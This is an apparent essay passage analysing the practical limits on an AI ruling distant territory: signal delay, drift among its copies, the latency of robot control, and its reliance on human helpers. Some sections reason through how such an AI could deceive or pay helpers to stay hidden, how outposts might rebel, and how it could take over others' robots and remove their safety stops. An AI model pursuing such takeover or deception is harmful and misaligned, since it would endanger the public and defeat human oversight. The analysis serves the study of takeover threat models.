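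Keith Henson, a writer on space settlement, draws a more drastic conclusion in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. He assumes minds that think a million times as fast as ours and won't tolerate conversational delays that feel longer than two seconds. Each community would have to fit within about 300 metres, and he imagines some 28 million minds packed into a sphere in the deep ocean, where the water would cool them. He doubts that a single polity could survive delays of thousands of years, and blames failing communications for part of the Roman Empire's collapse. He gives an experienced delay of 2,169 years to the far side of Earth's orbit, but the distance implies about 63 years, and his two months for the Moon should be one.

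Hanson replies in *Henson On Ems* that the distance at which people can talk without delay has seldom determined the size of a culture. People shared a culture when messages took weeks, and many cultures remain now that people can talk almost instantly. Fast minds might have some unit of organisation as small as Henson's spheres, but they would also have important dealings over longer distances. The history of the trading companies supports this, since they lasted for generations despite waits of a year or more, although their directors often failed to get their way.

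### Delay against human opponents

Whether an order arrives too late depends on the delay ratio, which is the round-trip time of a message divided by the time events take to develop. The AI's thinking speed does not affect this ratio. Suppose human officers in Sydney plotted against a centre in New York, and their plot took 22 days to develop, as the one against Clive did. The round trip would take about 160 milliseconds, so the ratio would be less than one ten-millionth. A centre that thought a million times as fast as the officers could do almost two days' worth of thinking while it waited for each answer, but the officers would have only those 160 milliseconds to act.

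Even the fastest human threats leave an AI plenty of time. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about five minutes to fly between Islamabad and Delhi, which leaves people hardly any time to deliberate. For an AI with 16,000 km between its centre and its outpost, the delay ratio would be about 0.0005.

Thinking faster shortens the real round trip, because the centre spends less time on its answer. Suppose a human headquarters needs a day to consider a question from Sydney. An AI that thinks a million times as fast needs only 0.09 seconds, so the answer reaches Sydney about a quarter of a second after the question left. If the AI became ten times faster again, the round trip would fall only to 0.17 seconds, because nearly all of the remaining time is the signal's journey. The delay the AI experiences would rise from two days to more than two weeks.

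A commenter on *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay about fast minds and the speed of light, objects that it is anthropomorphic to assume an AI would mind waiting, and that what matters is whether the result is worth the wait. This seems right, but limited. A copy might do other work while waiting for the answer, or its operator could pause it and use the computer for something else.

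If a copy has nothing else to do while it waits for a reply, the delay it experiences measures how much thinking the AI forgoes. The delay also matters for drift, because a copy that keeps working may change while it waits. If a copy had a 1 per cent chance of drifting on each day it experienced, a copy on Mars running at 10,000 times human speed would have about a 95 per cent chance of drifting before it heard back from Earth. A supervisor on Earth could do little about this, so the outpost would need fresh copies of its own to check its work, or would have to run more slowly.

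*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* argues that cultures grow more alike when ideas travel quickly relative to the speed of thought. Electronic minds could reverse that trend, since thought could speed up a millionfold without messages speeding up to match. Exact copies of an AI would start out much more alike than human cultures, but they could accumulate centuries of separate experience in a few months.

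### When the opponents are fast too

The delay ratio changes when the AI faces a rival that also thinks fast. Suppose human engineers would take a day to change the defences of a computer network. A rival AI that thought 1,000 times as fast could do it in 86 seconds, and an order from New York to Sydney about the old defences would still arrive in time. If the rival thought a million times as fast, it would need 0.086 seconds. The delay ratio would be about 1.9, and the order would usually arrive too late.

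Sandberg writes that nothing changes if a controller and the thing it controls both speed up, but the parts of a system fall out of sync if local processing speeds up and communication doesn't. He applies this to empires, where a capital can't hold a province if its troops take longer to arrive than the rebels need to entrench themselves. One solution is to give local governors enough power to respond. Faster processing strengthens the case for decentralising, because rebellions can also happen faster. It may also give outposts a motive to rebel, since a fast outpost would gain from no longer having to wait for a distant centre. That motive would be strong only if the copy of the AI running the outpost had drifted from the centre's goals.

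Stock and commodity traders already have this problem. Duke Today (2022) reports that they use a chain of microwave towers to send signals from New Jersey to Chicago and back in eight milliseconds, and that tests found the chain reliably faster than fibre even in bad weather. According to Sandberg, researchers have claimed that a one-millisecond advantage is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Humans can't compete at such speeds, and a trading program can't always consult a distant headquarters. If a price went out of date after 20 microseconds, a program could get an answer in time only from a computer within 3 km.

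Sandberg also warns about programs acting before anyone can check the facts. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War of 1973, and oil prices jumped. Once the market had started to move, it made little sense for traders to act only on the truth. Copies of an AI that had to respond before the centre could correct them might make this mistake together.

Delay also matters when copies have to work something out between themselves while events move quickly. Suppose two copies need to exchange 100 questions and answers, and a human would need ten seconds to think about each exchange. At human speed, copies in New York and Sydney would take about 17 minutes, of which only 16 seconds would be signal delay. If they thought a million times as fast, they would still need 16 seconds and would spend nearly all of it waiting. Two equally fast copies 100 metres apart in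 the same building could finish in about a thousandth of a second. An AI spread across the world could therefore lose to a rival that kept its copies together, if the contest depended on settling such questions quickly. But the rival would have fewer copies present elsewhere.

Much of the conflict between rulers depends on moving troops and building ships and factories, which takes about as long however fast the commanders think. A rival AI would therefore make orders go out of date sooner mainly in trading, hacking, negotiation and other contests carried out by exchanging information.

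### Earth, the Moon, Mars and the stars

On Earth, premise 1 holds despite the speed of light when the AI's opponents are human. Places on the surface are at most about 20,000 km apart, so a round trip over a direct fibre link would take at most about 0.2 seconds, and no human rebellion or government moves quickly enough to exploit that delay. Against an equally fast rival, the centre would have to leave the quickest decisions to local copies of the AI. This does little harm if those copies are loyal and their decisions don't depend much on one another.

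The Moon is nearly as easy to govern as Sydney, but Mars is harder. A message and its answer take about 6 minutes when Mars is closest to Earth and 44 when it is farthest away. Even at 44 minutes, the delay ratio for a 22-day plot among human settlers would be only about 0.001, but an accident that was over in a minute would need a decision on the spot, as Mars rovers sometimes make already. A rival AI on Mars would not have to be very fast to escape control from Earth. If it thought 33 times as fast as a person, it could change its defences as much in 44 minutes as a person could in a day.

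Mars also fails Sandberg's test for an empire, which depends on when the troops arrive. With present rockets the voyage takes more than half a year, and good launch windows come only about every 26 months. The centre could send a new copy of itself to Mars at the speed of light, but only if someone there was willing to run it. Rebels who controlled the computers would refuse, and the centre would have to wait for a ship, much as London did in 1766.

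The delay between stars would be longer than in any early modern empire, even for an AI that thought no faster than a human. If Clive had sent the plan for his one-year salt society to Proxima Centauri, the reply would have arrived more than seven years after the society ended.

The copies could make such a wait seem short by thinking more slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, 8.5 years would feel like about three days. But the people or machines around them would not slow down, so a rival would have the full 8.5 years to act. An interstellar centre could send general policies and news, but it would have to leave nearly every urgent decision to copies whose loyalty it could check only after a delay of years.

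## Robots, drones and human helpers acting on the spot

Premise 6 is that whatever carries out the centre's orders in the physical world does so as the centre intended. An order can cross the Earth in about a tenth of a second, which is fast enough to govern people but often too slow to keep a robot upright. The robot therefore needs some control software of its own, which is often not a copy of the central AI. People can also act for an AI, but they have their own aims.

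### How long a robot can wait

A standing robot resembles a rod balanced on its end, because both fall unless something keeps correcting them. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give the longest delay at which a simple controller can keep a rod upright, if it responds to how far the rod leans and how fast it is tipping:

longest delay = √(4L ÷ 3g)

Here L is the length of the rod and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a rod of 1.7 metres, about the height of a person, the limit is 0.48 seconds with a perfect controller. By their figures, the limit falls to about 0.30 seconds if the controller's response to the lean can be 10 per cent too strong or too weak, and to 0.15 seconds if the error can reach 50 per cent.

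The network is only one source of delay. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) gives measurements from a robot run by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The camera and its connection took about 50 milliseconds, the model took 62, and the robot's motors took 15 to respond, for a total of about 127. If the model ran in New York and the robot were in Sydney, the 160-millisecond round trip would raise the total to about 287. That is barely quick enough for the controller with 10 per cent errors, and the one with 50 per cent errors would need an answer in about half that time.

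Unlike a rod, a humanoid robot can take a step to save itself, but it also has to place its feet and absorb shoves. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) concludes that planning and learning can tolerate the delay of using a server, but balance needs fast control on the robot because a late update can make it fall. Frequent corrections also matter. In *Hold My Beer* (2025), a humanoid took 0.60 seconds to remove most of the error in its hand's movement after a disturbance when it adjusted its upper body 33 times a second, and 0.17 seconds when it adjusted 100 times a second.

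Grasping allows a little more time, since an arm bolted to a table doesn't have to keep its balance. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes two-handed assembly work in which the robots' movements are corrected ten times a second, which allows 100 milliseconds per correction. The model, running on a server, takes 70 to 80 milliseconds, and handling the images takes at least another 1.5 to 3. That leaves between 17 and 28 milliseconds for the network, so the server could be at most about 1,800 to 3,000 km away by direct fibre.

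A nearby server can respond faster than a computer inside the robot. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) estimates that a common on-board computer can hardly run several leading models ten times a second. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) finds that a server usually responds sooner, even over Wi-Fi, and that the on-board computer is faster only when the link is slow or the data centre is far away. An AI that controlled a city might therefore run its robots from a building there. That building would be part of the outpost, and an enemy could jam its links to the robots.

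Engineers can also design a robot to tolerate old instructions. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a large model on a server and a small controller beside the robot. During training they often gave the large model out-of-date images, which pushed it to send information that stays useful for a while, such as which object to pick up. The controller combined the latest message with its own current view. In a small test with a real arm and a second added to the round trip, the arm succeeded in 8 of 10 static trials and 7 of 10 dynamic ones, while a rival method failed every time. This is delegation again, because the centre chooses the object and the controller chooses the movement.

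### A slow planner and a fast controller

*Helix*, a design that the American robot company Figure announced in 2025, puts both parts inside the robot. A planner interprets the scene and the instruction, then passes a string of numbers summarising the goal to a much smaller controller, which moves the upper body. The version described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) extends the controller to the whole body and adds a separate network for balance. The last column of the table shows how far away a server could be and still answer within one update, assuming direct fibre and no computing time. The sizes given for the planner and movement controller are from the 2025 version.

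| Part | Weights | Updates per second | Farthest possible server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 7 billion | 7 to 9 | 12,000 to 15,000 km |
| Movement controller | 80 million | 200 | 525 km |
| Balance network | 10 million | 1,000 | 105 km |

Google first divided the work differently. The system in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) runs its larger part in a data centre and a small part on the robot. Google used a distilled model, a smaller one trained to imitate a bigger one, and cut the larger part's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The whole system takes about 250 milliseconds to turn an image into movement, but each response contains several movements, so the robot can still receive 50 commands a second.

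Google then released a model that runs entirely on the robot and needs no network. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, reports that it succeeded at new tasks about 68 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for the larger model, after training on fewer than 100 examples of each task. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes the successors Google announced in July 2026, which are still separate models: one for reasoning, one for movement, and one efficient enough to run on the robot.

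Premise 3, that the agents are copies sharing the centre's goals, doesn't cover these controllers. Figure's balance network has one seven-hundredth as many weights as the planner. It was trained in simulation to reproduce recorded human movements, whereas the planner started from a model trained on internet material. Even a perfectly loyal centre could send orders to a robot whose software had never learned the centre's goals.

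A network that turns joint positions into motor commands seems unlikely to act as Frere did towards the Zulus, because it has no obvious way to form a policy of its own. It is more likely to fail in a situation that its training didn't cover. If an on-board model accepts written instructions, an enemy who captured the robot might also be able to give it new ones.

Robots of the same type can at least have identical controllers. Figure had two robots with the same neural network weights put away groceries together, including items that neither had handled before. But Nguyen and colleagues note that skills learned on one kind of body don't transfer to another until engineers have matched the joints and sensors. They also warn that an unsafe skill can spread over a network to a whole fleet, which would be a common-cause error.

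The centre may also misjudge what its robots have done, even if they obey every order. Google's July 2026 reasoning model watches a robot's video and decides when to start the next step. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) tested whether it could sort moments in a task into five stages, from barely begun to nearly finished. It was right 57.4 per cent of the time, better than the other models they compared. On the easier task of finding when a particular event happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, it was right 91.3 per cent of the time. A planner that makes such mistakes might order a robot to carry away a box before the robot has finished closing it.

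### Plans sent to Mars

Mars rovers show that a distant planner and a local controller can work well together. Operators on Earth can't steer a rover directly because the signal takes too long. They study pictures of the ground, mark waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the whole route. The rover *Perseverance* then uses its AutoNav system to steer round obstacles between them.

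In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to choose the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover on Mars. Claude worked on Earth, using images taken from orbit and data on the slopes. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

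The engineers had to correct the plan in places. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that pictures from the rover's cameras, which the model had not received, gave a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow passage, so the engineers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic describes the changes as minor, and it has an interest in presenting its model well, but the example shows that a planner can lack information that a camera on the spot has already recorded.

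Mars was about 362 million km from Earth at the time, so sending a picture and getting an answer would have taken 40 minutes. At its average speed on the second drive, which lasted two and a half hours, the rover would have covered about 66 metres in that time, far enough to run into unseen hazards. The earlier rover *Spirit* got stuck in sand in 2009 and never moved again. But Martian rocks stay still and the rover has no enemies, and the operators can spend as long as they like planning a route. An outpost in hostile territory would rarely have these advantages.

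### Drones under jamming

Operators in Ukraine usually fly small attack drones by radio, watching video from the drone's camera. The enemy tries to jam the signal, and jamming can cut it just as the drone nears its target. Engineers have responded in two ways, and each has a drawback.

Some drones can finish the approach alone. The operator marks a target on the video while the link still works, and a program on the drone then keeps the target centred in the picture. The program only has to do this briefly, because a drone flying at 100 km an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. But if the link has failed and the operator learns during those 18 seconds that the lorry ahead is carrying civilians, no order can reach the drone, and the program tracks only a shape, with no information about why the operator chose it.

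Other drones unreel an optical fibre behind them, often 10 to 20 km long. Radio jamming can't affect the fibre, and a signal takes only about a fifth of a millisecond to travel 20 km and back, so the operator keeps control until the end of the flight. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break. It also ties the drone to a launch site that the enemy can attack. A centre on another continent would still need a working link to that site, or a copy of itself there that could act without one.

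Both methods work because someone has already decided what the drone is for. Guarding a road for a month would require many more decisions, such as whether to let an approaching family pass, and a program that follows a shape can't make them.

### People who work for an AI

An AI without suitable machines could use people instead. People can repair a generator, talk their way past a guard and recover from a fall without help, but premises 3 and 4 don't imply that they share the centre's goals. The AI might pay, persuade or deceive them.

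An AI that pays human helpers has the same problems with them that the East India Company had. A helper may do less than he reports, sell the equipment, or take money from both sides. Suppose a driver earns £2,000 a month more from the AI than he could elsewhere and expects the work to last another year. He would give up £24,000 by informing the police, so a reward of £30,000 might tempt him. With only a month of work left, £3,000 might be enough. The AI could promise him a large bonus at the end, but he would have to believe it, and no court would enforce the promise if the work was illegal.

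Some helpers may believe in what they think the AI is doing. They need less pay and may take risks that no hired driver would, but they can disagree with it about how to serve the cause, as Frere did with the Cabinet. They may also refuse an order that conflicts with their reason for joining.

A deceived helper can reveal little of the plan because he knows little of it. An AI could divide a job so that each person sees only an ordinary delivery or repair. But a helper who doesn't know the plan can't use his judgement to help the AI. If he thinks he is delivering laboratory supplies to a school, he won't think to report that police are watching the building next door. He may also leave or go to the police once he discovers what the work was for.

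Numbers make secrecy harder. If each of 100 helpers has an independent 1 per cent chance of going to the authorities in a given month, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. With ten helpers it is just under 10 per cent. This matters most to an AI that has to hide. One that already ruled openly could survive many informers, much as the Company survived many dishonest clerks.

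An AI also may not need its human helpers to be loyal. Cortés's local allies had their own reasons to fight, and he needed their help only while those reasons lasted. An AI might find people whose interests matched its own for long enough. It would then depend on a coalition that its copies' loyalty to one another would not hold together.

### Watching the helpers

An AI could watch its human helpers far more closely than a trading company could watch its clerks. It could assign a copy of itself to each helper, check every receipt and follow the work through a camera. The Company could never have afforded an honest inspector for every clerk, but an AI with enough computing power might be able to supervise every helper this way.

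Better detection would deter some cheating. For the Calcutta councillor with only his salary to lose, raising the chance of being caught from one in ten to nine in ten would increase the expected penalty from £35 to £315 a year. That might stop him from padding his expenses, though not from committing a fraud worth thousands.

Watching human helpers works best against misconduct they would otherwise hide. It does much less to stop an engineer from openly refusing to continue, or a driver from switching off his camera and walking into a police station. A helper with special skills can also claim that a repair is impossible, and the copy of the AI watching him has to know enough about the machine to tell whether he is lying. The AI can stop a helper's pay from anywhere, but it needs someone else on the spot who is willing to detain him or recover stolen equipment. Watching also depends on video,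 which a low-bandwidth link might not be able to carry.

### How far robots are from replacing them

Robots that could do the same work as human staff would remove the problem of private aims and the risk of refusal that comes with it. In late 2026, robots can do impressive things in prepared settings. Figure's Helix 02 robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, completing 61 actions in four minutes without human help. According to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, the company gave no error rate and didn't say how many attempts the robot needed. The dishes were plastic, and it is unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen.

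Google makes similar claims with similar limits. Parada's 2026 announcement describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and shows a humanoid fetching a watering can and putting it on a shelf. She also writes that the robots need to move faster and that Google is still working towards human speed and precision. Soldiers and mechanics, by contrast, work for hours in places that nobody has arranged for them.

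Robots have become better at getting up after a fall. *ReLoco* (2026) reports 47 trials in which a standing humanoid was disturbed. The robot stayed on its feet in 5, fell and got up again in 34, and triggered its hardware protection in the other 8. Getting up took between two and three seconds on average, depending on how the robot was lying. The trials were meant to study recovery, so they are a poor guide to how often the robot would fall at work. Still, *Physical AI* (2026) advises designers to allow for a humanoid falling and to plan how it should resume its task afterwards.

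Robots' limited abilities may be a bigger obstacle than their cost. Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, which mass production could bring below $1. At $18, a force of 10,000 robots working day and night would cost about $1.6 billion a year. Many governments could pay that, but according to the paper, robots able to match people at every task would need significant technological progress. Nguyen and colleagues report that Tesla aims to be able to build up to 10 million humanoids, but that production target doesn't show what the robots will be able to do.

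An AI might instead take over robots that other people had built. Forethought raises this possibility for military robots. The AI would inherit the robots' controllers and perhaps their safety rules. Hansen and Xu report that Google's reasoning model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes close and restarts it once the area is clear. That is sensible in a factory, but a defender could halt a whole line of such robots by walking up to them, unless the AI had replaced the model that stops them.

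Machines are closer to replacing people in violence than in government. Drones and missiles can already destroy things at a distance. Holding a town means searching houses, repairing pipes and dealing with residents who want the occupier to leave, and much of that work still needs people. Robots also need people to replace their batteries, mend their joints and keep their factories supplied. Until machines can do this work too, an AI with an army of robots would still depend on human mechanics, who might go on strike.
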